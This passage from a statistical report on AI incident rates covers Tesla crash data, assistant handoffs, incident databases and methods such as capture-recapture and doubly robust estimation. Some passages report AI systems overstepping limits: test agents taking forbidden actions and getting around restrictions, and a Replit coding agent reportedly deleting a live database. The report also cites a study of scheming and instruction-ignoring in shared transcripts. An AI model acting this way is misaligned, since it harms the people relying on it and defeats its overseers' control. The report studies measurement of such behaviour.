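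The effect was larger for Tesla's Autopilot. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined Tesla's safety reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, which implied that Autopilot had a 43% lower crash rate than manual driving with active safety features. Goodall estimated that 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with about 30% of the manual miles. In a large US study of ordinary drivers, crashes were about twice as frequent per mile off freeways as on them. After Goodall adjusted for road type, Autopilot's advantage shrank to 10%.

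The adjustment is rough because the road shares come from a study of only 28 vehicles, and Goodall had to treat roads with high speed limits as freeways. He also assumed that the twofold difference applied to Teslas, both with and without Autopilot. Still, the result shows that most of a large apparent benefit can come from where people drive.

Tesla now compares FSD with manual driving separately for each class of road, and reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The mix of road classes can't explain that gap, but drivers may still choose easier conditions within each class. Tesla says its fleet data doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and acknowledges possible "selection effects". It describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. Koopman gives the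 example of sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD switch off. The driver then has to drive a dangerous stretch manually, and any crash there more than 5 seconds after FSD switches off counts as a manual-driving crash.

Tesla has also tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities, which partly addresses the problem by removing the driver's choice of road. Tesla separately reports no collisions "due to" FSD's performance in about 793,000 miles of driving by its European test fleet, but this result is less informative. Counting crashes by cause, rather than by how recently FSD was active, requires someone to judge each crash. Also, at the rates Tesla has claimed for North America (one major collision per 5 million miles and one minor collision per 1.5 million), it would expect only about 0.7 collisions of any cause in that distance, so zero is unsurprising.

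### Tesla's revised figures

In January 2023, Tesla changed its published crash rates for previous years. It had earlier given separate manual rates for driving with and without active safety features, and it replaced them with one rate for all driving without Autopilot. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared the old and new versions. The averages below cover 11 quarters, from mid-2018 to early 2021, in crashes per 100 million miles:

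| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 27.6 | 27.0 |
| Manual, with active safety features | 48.7 | no longer separate |
| Manual, without active safety features | 69.7 | no longer separate |
| All driving without Autopilot | not given | 71.3 |

The new manual rate is, on average, higher than both old ones. It should lie between them, and close to the lower one because Teslas switch on automatic emergency braking by default at the start of each drive. Before the revision, the reported crash rate for Autopilot was 43% lower than for manual driving in cars with active safety features. With the new manual rate, the difference for the same years is 62%.

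Tesla said it had found crashes in which no airbag or similar restraint deployed, crashes it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. Removing crashes lowers a crash rate and removing miles raises it, so these corrections could move the figures in either direction. Tesla didn't publish the underlying crash counts and mileages, so Goodall couldn't tell whether the corrections explain the new manual rate, or whether Tesla also classified the driving differently or left out some data.

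Koopman makes a related criticism of the baseline in Tesla's November 2025 report. Tesla reported 8.9 million highway miles per major collision with FSD and 1.5 million for the average US vehicle, a ratio of 5.9. But the average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks many newer safety features. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features went 5 million miles per major collision, and using them as the baseline reduces the ratio to 1.8.

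He also argues that the worst crashes may be missing, because a crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. The US average includes crashes in which a vehicle needed towing but no airbag deployed, while Tesla's count of its own major collisions excludes them.

Tesla agrees that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct and presents the US average as supporting evidence. It chose a federal database of tow-away crashes because those crashes were closest in severity to its own major collisions. It also points out that many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes the US average look safer and the comparison less favorable to FSD. O'Kane reports that Tesla publishes no injury rates because it collects its data automatically from the cars, and that it regards airbag deployment as a reliable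 proxy for severity. Koopman replies that Tesla has to report injuries and deaths to NHTSA anyway.

Koopman concludes that the report is not useful for judging FSD's safety, and that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. That seems right for the comparison with the average US car. The comparison by road class is somewhat better evidence because both sides use the same make of car, but it can't separate the effect of FSD from the effect of drivers' choices.

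### Counting takeovers instead of crashes

California long required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, meaning times when the technology failed or a test driver had to take control for safety. Journalists and companies often used these reports to rank developers by miles per disengagement.

The disengagement rate is a poor measure of safety because handing control to the driver may be the right decision. Suppose company A tests in a busy city centre and its drivers take over 50 times in 100,000 miles, with no crashes. Company B tests on quiet suburban roads, and its drivers take over once in 100,000 miles but fail to intervene before two crashes. B looks 50 times better by this measure. The rate counts justified and needless takeovers alike, leaves out takeovers that should have happened, and doesn't account for the difficulty of the roads. It also gives companies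 a reason to discourage test drivers from intervening.

Other data can fill some of these gaps. Goodall notes that California also requires reports of all crashes and of the miles driven in automated and manual mode, so a crash rate can be calculated. NHTSA's order extended crash reporting nationwide in 2021. In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on system failures and other specified events.

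### Handoffs by text assistants

A limit of a few seconds works for cars because a crash usually follows soon after the mistake that caused it, and sensors can record the impact. Harm from a text assistant can take days to appear, and the provider may never hear of it.

Suppose the clinic's assistantAdvises the man to double his dose of blood-pressure tablets, and he feels faint. The nurse who takes over doesn't see that advice and tells him to rest. He keeps taking the double dose and collapses four days later. A 24-hour limit would not count his collapse against the assistant, even though he was still following its advice. If the nurse had told him to return to his normal dose and he had done so, a collapse four days later would be much weaker evidence against the assistant. When the mistake is bad advice, whether someone corrected it in time matters more than the time since the handoff.

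A longer limit would include more of these harms, but also more coincidences. If 1% of a clinic's patients go to hospital in any given month, about 10 of every 1,000 patients handed to a nurse will go within 30 days, whatever the assistant told them. To identify the coincidences, the clinic would need to compare these patients with similar patients who never used the assistant, or have someone review each case. The comparison would also have a selection problem, because patients decide which questions to bring to an assistant, much as drivers decide where to switch on FSD.

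No standard time limit appears to exist for counting harms that occur after a text assistant hands a case to a person, and it is unclear whether any provider has published its own. Customer-service companies publish time limits for counting successes, such as Intercom's 24 hours and Zendesk's 72. Under either rule, if the assistant had kept the blood-pressure case and the man had stopped replying, the company could have recorded a success before he collapsed.

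## Turning incident counts into rates

If the man with the blood-pressure tablets collapses, his case may never appear in any public count of AI failures. Several organisations try to keep such counts, mostly from news reports. In 2026 the crowd-sourced AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor listed 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Neither total is a rate, because a count of records depends on three things:

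recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. If the number of recorded incidents triples in a year while exposure doubles and the share of incidents recorded rises by half, the incident rate per unit of use hasn't changed (2 × 1.5 = 3). Calculating that rate from recorded incidents therefore requires knowing or estimating both exposure and the share recorded.

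### From harm to database entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six stages that an incident must pass before it enters a public database. A handoff can interfere with most of them, as the blood-pressure case shows:

- Detection: someone has to be able to notice the harm. The man collapses four days after the conversation, when the clinic has already closed his case.
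- Attribution: someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. The nurse spoke to him last, so the clinic logs the collapse as the nurse's error.
- Recording: a record has to exist and survive. The assistant's advice is in a chat log and the nurse's is in the patient file. If the clinic deletes its chat logs after 30 days, an investigator will find only the nurse's half.
- Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who reports it. The clinic has little reason to publicise the case, and the man's family can't tell a journalist about the assistant if they blame the nurse.
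- Capture: the database has to pick up the report. The AI Incident Database depends on submissions, and 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866. The OECD monitor uses a language model to sort clusters of news articles.
- Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms in which an AI system is "implicated", which would cover this case. The Agent Incident Registry also accepts cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output, but only if they involve a feature of AI agents such as tool use or retrieval.

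The pass rates below are invented. Each applies to the incidents that passed the previous stage, so the losses compound. The two groups differ only in attribution and recording, where a handoff probably causes the most incidents to be lost.

| Stage | Pass rate, kept cases | Left of 1,000 | Pass rate, handed-off cases | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 500 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 60% | 300 | 12% | 60 |
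| Recording | 80% | 240 | 40% | 24 |
| Disclosure | 20% | 48 | 20% | 4.8 |
| Capture | 25% | 12 | 25% | 1.2 |
| Scope | 75% | 9 | 75% | 0.9 |

None of these pass rates looks implausibly low, but just 9 of every 1,000 harms in kept cases reach the database, and about 1 of every 1,000 in handed-off cases.

A shift towards handoffs can therefore make the count fall while harm rises. Suppose that in the first year there are 1,000 harms in cases the assistants keep and 1,000 in cases they hand off, which together produce about 10 records. In the second year, assistants hand off more of their difficult cases, and there are 500 harms in kept cases and 2,000 in handed-off ones. These produce about 6 records (4.5 + 1.8), so the count has dropped by more than a third while harm has risen by a quarter.

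The share of each kind of incident that reaches a database is unknown, but some kinds are clearly more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include acute, dramatic and unmistakably AI-related harm to English-speaking consumers, and to miss slow or diffuse harm that is hard to attribute. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral is in the first group, while a patient getting worse after advice from both an assistant and a nurse is closer to the second.

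*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) labels the role that the AI system played in each of its 487 records. In 380 the agent itself acted, and in 36 a person acted on its output. The second group is the nearest category to handoffs, though not the same, and real harm occurred in 31 of the 36. Such harm may be rare, or people may rarely trace it to the AI system, and the registry doesn't show which.

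### Users, conversations, messages or runs

Even a company that knows all its incidents has to choose what to divide them by. According to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Suppose an assistant with the same share of at-risk users has 1 million users in a week, who hold 5 million conversations and send 50 million messages. The 1,500 at-risk users show signs of risk in 2,000 conversations and 6,000 messages.

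| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.15%, or 1 in 667 |
| Conversations | 2,000 ÷ 5,000,000 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Messages | 6,000 ÷ 50,000,000 | 0.012%, or 1 in 8,333 |

The rates per user, per conversation and per message are all correct, but they have different uses. The rate per user is useful to a health official who wants to know how many people may need help. The rate per conversation shows how often the assistant faces such a situation, and the rate per message helps an engineer who has to screen every message. The rate per message is the easiest to misread as a measure of danger, because it falls if people send more messages about recipes, even if the number of people at risk stays the same.

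The rate also depends on the period it covers. If the same people show signs of risk every week, the yearly share of this assistant's users is still 0.15%. If they are different people each week and the million users stay the same, it is 7.8%. We can't tell from a weekly figure alone which is closer to the true yearly share.

OpenAI's 0.15% describes the people who came to the assistant in danger, so it helps measure exposure to harmful replies. The harm rate would instead be the share of those conversations in which the assistant replied badly.

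For agents, the usual denominators are tasks or runs, where a run is one attempt at a task. Suppose testers run an agent 100 times and find 20 forbidden actions, all in the same 8 runs. They could report 20 forbidden actions per 100 runs, or forbidden actions in 8% of runs. The second figure is a better estimate of how likely a single run is to go wrong. It is also a safer basis for a margin of error, because actions within a run aren't independent: an agent that has got around one restriction may well get around the next. The 95% interval for 8 runs in 100 is about 4% to 15%.

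Handoffs can also inflate the denominator. In the example, 28 harms in 1,000 cases gave an all-case rate of 2.8%. If the company's software opens a new conversation each time the assistant transfers a case to staff, the 200 handoffs turn those 1,000 cases into 1,200 conversations. The rate per conversation is then 2.3%, and each additional handoff lowers it further.

### Estimating exposure from outside

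Outsiders seldom know how many conversations or tasks a company's systems handle, so they use a proxy, a quantity they can measure and hope rises and falls with that number. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for US conversations in which people sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how many of these conversations involved an AI system encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

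| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases in those OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

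The number of OECD entries grew almost tenfold, but most were duplicates or general stories about chatbots and self-harm. The researchers estimate that the total number of bad responses rose while the rate per conversation fell.

To estimate exposure, the researchers multiplied the estimated number of weekly US users of all conversational AI systems by OpenAI's 0.15% for the whole period. The estimated number of users rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The researchers based the rate of bad responses on OpenAI's tests of its successive default models, which implied a rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

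The numerator is therefore the denominator multiplied by OpenAI's test results. Any error in the overall number of users cancels out, and the fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from those results. OpenAI ran the tests on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as quickly. The researchers rate their confidence as medium. When they simulated the uncertainty, exposure rose and harm per conversation fell in 59% of the outcomes, both rose in 10%, and the rest fitted no category.

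They treat the incident databases as a lower limit on harm, since the true number can't be below the number recorded, but the recorded number may itself be too high. Their language model estimated the harm in the 12 entries from 2025 at 10,014 to 110,025 conversations, almost all of it from two entries. One of the two concerned OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a figure for people at risk seems to have been counted as harm.

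Self-driving cars are a better test because California requires reports of their collisions and mileage. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used methods from disease surveillance, where case counts are also late and incomplete. They divided 39 incidents from the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million autonomous miles to get a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. Over four years, the number of incidents was flat and the rate per mile appeared to fall, but the fall was not statistically significant.

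That rate includes incidents from outside California but only miles driven in the state, which inflates it. The database also misses many collisions, which lowers the rate. It recorded at most 4 incidents a month from 2019 to early 2025, while California's mandatory reports reached 22 a month.

An incomplete count could still show a trend if it missed a constant share of incidents. Abraham and colleagues checked this by sorting each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents to a persistently high level, once with the news-based data and once with the mandatory reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its reported collisions dropped almost to zero, but the news-based measure rose because the media covered the suspension.

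News reports track car crashes poorly, and they probably track bad advice even worse because it leaves no physical evidence. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a statistical model can't classify a risk from such data alone, and recommend that experts combine the data with what they know about where and how companies use the systems. They illustrate this with their own reading of the self-driving record. A stronger test would have used experts who hadn't seen the mandatory reports.

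Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) have no measure of use comparable to mileage. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. Stars may show how available the tools are, but a popular phone app could produce millions of deepfakes without receiving any stars. The researchers accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use.

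### The falling ratio of incidents to usage

The broadest attempt at a rate comes from the insurance industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted a measure like road deaths per mile for the most advanced AI systems. They built two indices, each starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts. The usage index averages the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process and generate, and companies' spending on access to models, with spending counted twice.

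By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio had fallen to about 0.20 (3.77 ÷ 19.26), a drop of 80% in two years.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each of the series in turn, and it still ended between 0.11 and 0.31. They also list many weaknesses. There are only three yearly data points, and several series have no figures for 2023. Media attention affects how many incidents people submit. Counts of banned accounts and removed content include harm that the companies prevented, and they rise when a company gets better at detection. Reasoning models inflate the amount of text because they generate so much before they answer. The researchers claim only that usage is growing faster than incidents, not that they have measured an absolute rate.

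That modest claim seems right, but the size of the drop depends greatly on the denominator. Over two years, entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while spending on models grew 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell by 91%. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's enforcement figures grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so enforcement figures per message fell by only about 12%. The second comparison uses one company's data for both figures, but better detection may have raised the enforcement figures and hidden some of the improvement.

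Leaving out one series at a time also can't reveal a bias that affects all of them. If the share of incidents that reach the index had fallen by 80%, the ratio would have fallen just as far with no change in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown as AI has become routine. More handoffs to staff would also lower the ratio, because a conversation that staff finish still adds to usage, while any harm that follows is unlikely to enter the index.

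### Who publishes changes the count

Kumar and colleagues decline to calculate a rate at all. They state that no count in their registry estimates how often agents fail, how risky a vendor is or how well a safeguard works. Their data shows why. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, which might look like the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. But the share depends mainly on how each event became public:

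| How the event became public (all 487 records) | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, or attempted attack, in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researchers or vendors disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers publish twice as many demonstrations next year, the overall share with real harm will fall, although no agent has become safer. Among the 336 records, leaving out those from a single website raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. (The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.)

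The registry is still useful for questions that don't need a rate. One record is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, and test designers can then check whether their tests cover it. For example, InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, includes only attacks, while the registry contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered.

Researchers can allow for changes in attention by measuring it directly. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations shared on X (formerly Twitter). They looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. They found 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold, while the number of posts discussing the subject grew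 1.7-fold.

Growing interest is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the comparison doesn't account for growth in the use of agents, which could explain much of the rest. The ratio of 698 to 183,420, or 0.4%, also isn't an estimate of how often AI systems scheme, because the researchers used search terms to find transcripts likely to show scheming.

### Estimating unseen incidents from an overlap

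If two databases cover the same kind of incident, their overlap can give an idea of how many incidents both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose database A lists 60 incidents, database B lists 40, and 12 are on both lists. A contains 12 of B's 40 incidents, or 30%. If B's incidents are a fair sample of all incidents, A should also contain about 30% of the total, so the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. In general:

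estimated total = incidents in A × incidents in B ÷ incidents in both

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so the method suggests that another 112 are missing from both.

The crucial assumption is that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 200 incidents, but B's editors read A and copy 20 entries they would otherwise have missed. B now lists 60 incidents, 32 of them shared with A, and the estimate falls to 60 × 60 ÷ 32, or about 113, even though B is more complete than before.

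The estimate can be too low even if neither database copies from the other. Suppose 50 of the 200 incidents are dramatic and 150 are dull. Database A finds 40 dramatic incidents and 20 dull ones, and database B independently finds 30 and 10. The expected overlap is about 25 incidents, almost all dramatic, which gives an estimate of about 95 incidents in total. Because both databases tend to find the incidents that make good stories, they overlap more than chance would predict and look more complete than they are.

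AI incident databases have both problems. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many of their sources, since both depend heavily on news articles. Kumar and colleagues used existing incident databases as one of the 17 kinds of source for their registry. Sources can also pick up the same event from one another. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the story appeared first on X and then attracted wide attention. It is now also in the Agent Incident Registry. Finding it in three places doesn't help much in estimating how many similar deletions nobody posted about.

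Poor matching raises the estimate. The OECD monitor groups articles over four days, so an article that appears later can create a second entry for the same incident. If 15 of A's 60 incidents appear twice, its list grows to 75 and the estimate rises to 75 × 40 ÷ 12 = 250. If A's list has no duplicates but the analyst misses 4 of the 12 matches, the estimate is 60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300.

Removing duplicates is necessary for counting incidents, but it can also erase the record of how much the sources overlap. After removing duplicates, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These totals don't show how many incidents the sources had in common, so an analyst would need the lists from before the removal. Kumar and colleagues kept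 a record of how they merged 602 candidates into 487 records. However, they warn that their duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found, because their sources overlap and aren't random samples.

If the errors all make the estimate too low, it can still serve as a rough minimum. An estimate of 113 is closer to 200 than the original two lists' count of 88 is. But the analyst has to be sure that matching errors haven't raised the estimate.

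### Correcting for late reports

Recent months nearly always look safer than they were, because some of their incidents haven't reached the database yet. Nowcasting corrects for this by using past reporting delays to estimate how many reports are still to come.

Suppose half of the incidents that a database eventually records are there by the end of the month in which they happened, 80% are there three months later and 95% six months later. At the end of September, an analyst sees this:

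| Month of incident | Recorded so far | Share expected by now | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 38 | 95% | 40 |
| June | 32 | 80% | 40 |
| September | 20 | 50% | 40 |

The raw counts suggest that incidents have almost halved since March. After the correction, there is no change at all.

The newest figures are also the least certain. If September had by chance produced 15 or 25 reports instead of 20, the corrected count would have been 30 or 50. The correction also fails if delays change. If a new law makes companies report faster, so that 80% of September's incidents are already in the database, an analyst who still assumes 50% will report a large increase in incidents that didn't happen.

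Abraham and colleagues applied this method to the most recent six months of self-driving incidents and four months of deepfake incidents. The average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days, but the curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days. Most reports arrive quickly but a few arrive very late, so the average is a poor guide to how complete last month's count is. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 has been one day. The researchers call for methods that allow for delays that change over time.

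### Incidents that no source could record

Capture-recapture and nowcasting both extrapolate from recorded incidents. Suppose that, besides the 200 incidents in the earlier example, clinics logged 300 harms as nurses' errors and never connected them to an assistant. No journalist, volunteer or database could have listed these harms, so they are missing from A, B and the overlap. Capture-recapture therefore still gives an estimate of 200, although the true total is 500.

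Nowcasting also misses incidents that are never recorded, because it estimates reporting delays from incidents that were eventually recorded. "95% recorded" therefore means 95% of the incidents that will ever be recorded. If a nurse's file lists a harm under the wrong cause, waiting another year won't add it to the count.

A third database wouldn't help if it relied on the same kinds of reports. Someone has to go back to the clinic, sample the patients the assistant referred to a nurse, and find out what it told them and what happened next.

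## Estimating the results of handed-off cases

Going back to the clinic's patients would show how the handed-off cases ended, which is needed to calculate the all-case rate, even if no database holds the results. The no-handoff rate would remain open because it depends on how those cases would have ended with the assistant, which nobody can look up.

The 1,000 cases from the start of the report illustrate both tasks. The assistant kept 760 routine and 40 difficult cases, with 4 harms in each group. It handed off 40 routine and 160 difficult cases. Harm occurred in 20 of those 200 cases, but in this example the company doesn't know that yet.

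### Following up a sample

The company doesn't have to trace all 200 handed-off cases. It can draw 50 at random and find out how each one ended. If 5 of them ended in harm, the estimated all-case rate is:

(8 + 200 × 5/50) ÷ 1,000 = 2.8%

The estimate is exactly right only because this sample happened to contain the same share of harms as the full 200. An exact 95% interval for the number of harms among the 200 runs from 9 to 40, which puts the all-case rate between 1.7% and 4.8%. This range is wide, but even its lower end is well above the published 1.0%, so 50 phone calls are enough to show that the published rate understates the risk to customers. If the company traced 100 cases and found 10 harms, the range for the all-case rate would narrow to roughly 2% to 4%.

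This only works if the company finds out what happened to nearly everyone in the sample. Say it reaches 30 of the 50 people and 3 of them came to harm. The rate among those who answered is still 10%, but the other 20 people may differ from them. Someone in hospital may be unable to answer the phone, while a customer angry about a lost refund may be keen to talk. Depending on what happened to those 20, between 3 and 23 people in the sample came to harm, so the estimated all-case rate could be anything from 2.0% to 10.0%, before allowing for chance.

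Following up persistently with a small sample is therefore better than sending everyone a survey. If the company emailed all 200 people and 60 replied, 6 of whom reported harm, it would have more replies than before. But it would not know whether the other 140 were harmed, so the rate of harm across all cases could be anywhere from 1.4% to 15.4%.

The company also has to look for harm in kept cases the same way it does in handed-off ones. If it phones the people it handed to staff but waits for the others to complain, it will find more harm in the first group partly because it looked harder. The count of 8 harms among kept cases is therefore reliable only if someone has followed up those cases too. Medical researchers call a related problem differential verification, in which some patients get a different confirming test from the rest. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes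 a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the standard confirming test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of an embolism appeared later.

### Running the assistant unseen

Follow-up shows how the clerk or nurse handled a case, not how the assistant would have handled it, so it can't give the no-handoff rate. The most direct way to estimate that rate is to have the assistant finish the case without anyone acting on its answer. When the assistant hands a message to the nurse, a copy with handoffs switched off writes a full reply, which goes to a reviewer instead of the patient. If the copy tells the man with chest pain to rest, the reviewer can record the dangerous mistake without the man being harmed by it.

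A random sample of the handed-off cases is again enough. If reviewers judge that 4 of 50 unseen replies would have led to harm, the estimate for all 200 is 16. Adding the 8 harms among kept cases gives 24 per 1,000, a no-handoff rate of 2.4%.

The reviewers' judgment is the weak point, because an unseen reply shows what the assistant would have written but not what the patient would have done next. The patient might have ignored bad advice, or mentioned a symptom that would have led the assistant to correct itself. With an agent that issues refunds or edits files, the company also needs a copy of its systems for the agent to work on. Doctors face the same difficulty with cardiac arrest patients, because treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery they can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses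 experts' judgments of the outcomes that never occurred, but does not try to identify a single correct set of outcomes for all patients. A clinic could have two reviewers judge each unseen reply separately and report how often they disagree.

Outsiders usually can't run a company's assistant with handoffs switched off. Choe and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators require vendors to reveal what a system would have answered in an agreed share of the cases where it abstains. They add that evaluators need to know which cases the system tends to decline, as well as having a set of its predictions.

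### Weighting the cases the assistant kept

A company can also learn from the difficult cases that the assistant kept. They are rare among kept cases, so the kept-case rate underweights them, but the company can correct for that by giving them more weight.

There were 800 routine cases in all, of which the assistant kept 760, so a routine case had a 0.95 probability of staying with it. It kept 40 of the 200 difficult cases, a probability of 0.20. If it chose at random within each type, each difficult case it kept stands for five difficult cases that users brought. Each kept case therefore counts as 1 divided by its probability of being kept:

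4/0.95 + 4/0.20 = 4.2 + 20 = 24.2 harms per 1,000 cases, or 2.4%

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. In the earlier notation, h is 1 for a handed-off case and a is 1 for a case that would end in harm if the assistant finished it. Let e be the case's probability of being kept. Then:

no-handoff rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ (1 − h)·a ÷ e

If the assistant keeps a given case, which happens with probability e, the case adds a ÷ e to the sum. If it hands the case off, the case adds nothing. The average contribution is therefore e × (a ÷ e) = a, the same amount the case would add if the assistant never handed anything off. This is why the estimates are right on average, although individual ones can be too high or too low.

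The estimate of 2.4% is lower than the all-case rate of 2.8%, so the handoffs in this example seem to have increased harm. The assistant would have caused about 16 harms in the 200 cases it handed off, compared with the 20 that occurred when people took over.

But it should not dismiss its clerks yet, because most of the estimate comes from 4 harms in 40 cases. Each harm among the difficult kept cases adds five to the weighted total, which raises the estimate by half a percentage point. The estimate would have been 1.9% with 3 harms and 2.9% with 5, and at 2.9% the handoffs would seem to have helped slightly. The 95% interval for 4 in 40 runs from about 3% to 24%, so the no-handoff rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

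The company can get a firmer estimate by having the assistant keep a random selection of the difficult cases it would otherwise hand off. This is acceptable only where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as with questions about delivery dates, and never for reports of chest pain. For cases somewhat riskier than delivery questions, a clerk could check each answer before it goes out, and the company could count the answers the clerk had to stop.

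### Adding a prediction

Weighting uses only the probability that the assistant keeps a case. Another approach is to learn from the kept cases how to predict the chance of harm from what the company knows about a case, then average the predictions over all 1,000 cases. With only two types of case, both approaches give 24.2 expected harms, from 800 routine cases at a rate of 4/760 and 200 difficult ones at 4/40.

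Real conversations don't come in two neat types, so both the keeping probabilities and the predictions can be wrong. Choe and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which combines the two so that one can make up for errors in the other. If m is the predicted chance of harm when the assistant finishes a case, the estimator is:

no-handoff rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ [m + (1 − h)·(a − m) ÷ e]

The estimator starts from the prediction for every case. For each kept case, it then adds the gap between what happened and the prediction, weighted as before. (Choe and colleagues write it for a score where higher is better, but the algebra is the same.)

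Suppose an analyst can't tell routine cases from difficult ones. She might predict a 1% chance of harm for every case, or assume the assistant keeps every case with probability 0.8. The table shows the estimate when she makes one or both of these mistakes.

| Predicted chance of harm | Probability of being kept | Predicted harms | Correction | Estimated no-handoff rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for each type | Wrong (0.8 for all) | 24.2 | 0 | 2.4% |
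| Wrong (1% for all) | Right for each type | 10 | +14.2 | 2.4% |
| Wrong (1% for all) | Wrong (0.8 for all) | 10 | 0 | 1.0% |

In the second row, the analyst predicts 7.6 harms among the 760 routine kept cases but finds 4, a gap of −3.6, which becomes −3.8 after dividing by 0.95. She predicts 0.4 harms among the 40 difficult kept cases but finds 4, a gap of 3.6, which becomes 18 after dividing by 0.20. Adding the two adjusted gaps to the 10 predicted harms gives 24.2. If she makes both mistakes, her estimate equals the kept-case rate.

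In practice both inputs are usually somewhat wrong. Choe and colleagues show that the bias is then no larger than the typical error in one input times the typical error in the other, divided by the lowest probability of any case being kept. If both typical errors are 0.1 and the lowest probability is 0.2, the bias is at most 0.05. A bias that large may be tolerable when comparing the accuracy of two image classifiers, but it would make an estimate of a 2.4% harm rate useless.

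### How well it works in tests

Choe and colleagues first tested the estimator on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They scattered 2,000 points over a square, sorted them into two categories with a diagonal line, and flipped 15% of the labels at random. Classifier A used the correct line, and classifier B used a curved one. Each abstained 80% of the time near its own boundary and 20% of the time elsewhere.

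A was right on 86% of all points and B on 74%. On the points each one answered, A was right 86% of the time and B 81%, because B had abstained on many points it would have gotten wrong. Comparing only the answered points therefore gives a gap of 5 percentage points, less than half the true gap of 12.

The researchers then estimated the gap 1,000 times from fresh data with each of three methods. A valid 95% interval should miss the true gap in about 5% of runs.

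| Method | Missed, linear models | Missed, random forests | Missed, combined models | Interval width, combined models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 100% | 64% | 91% | 0.01 |
| Weighting only | 76% | 14% | 3% | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.06 |

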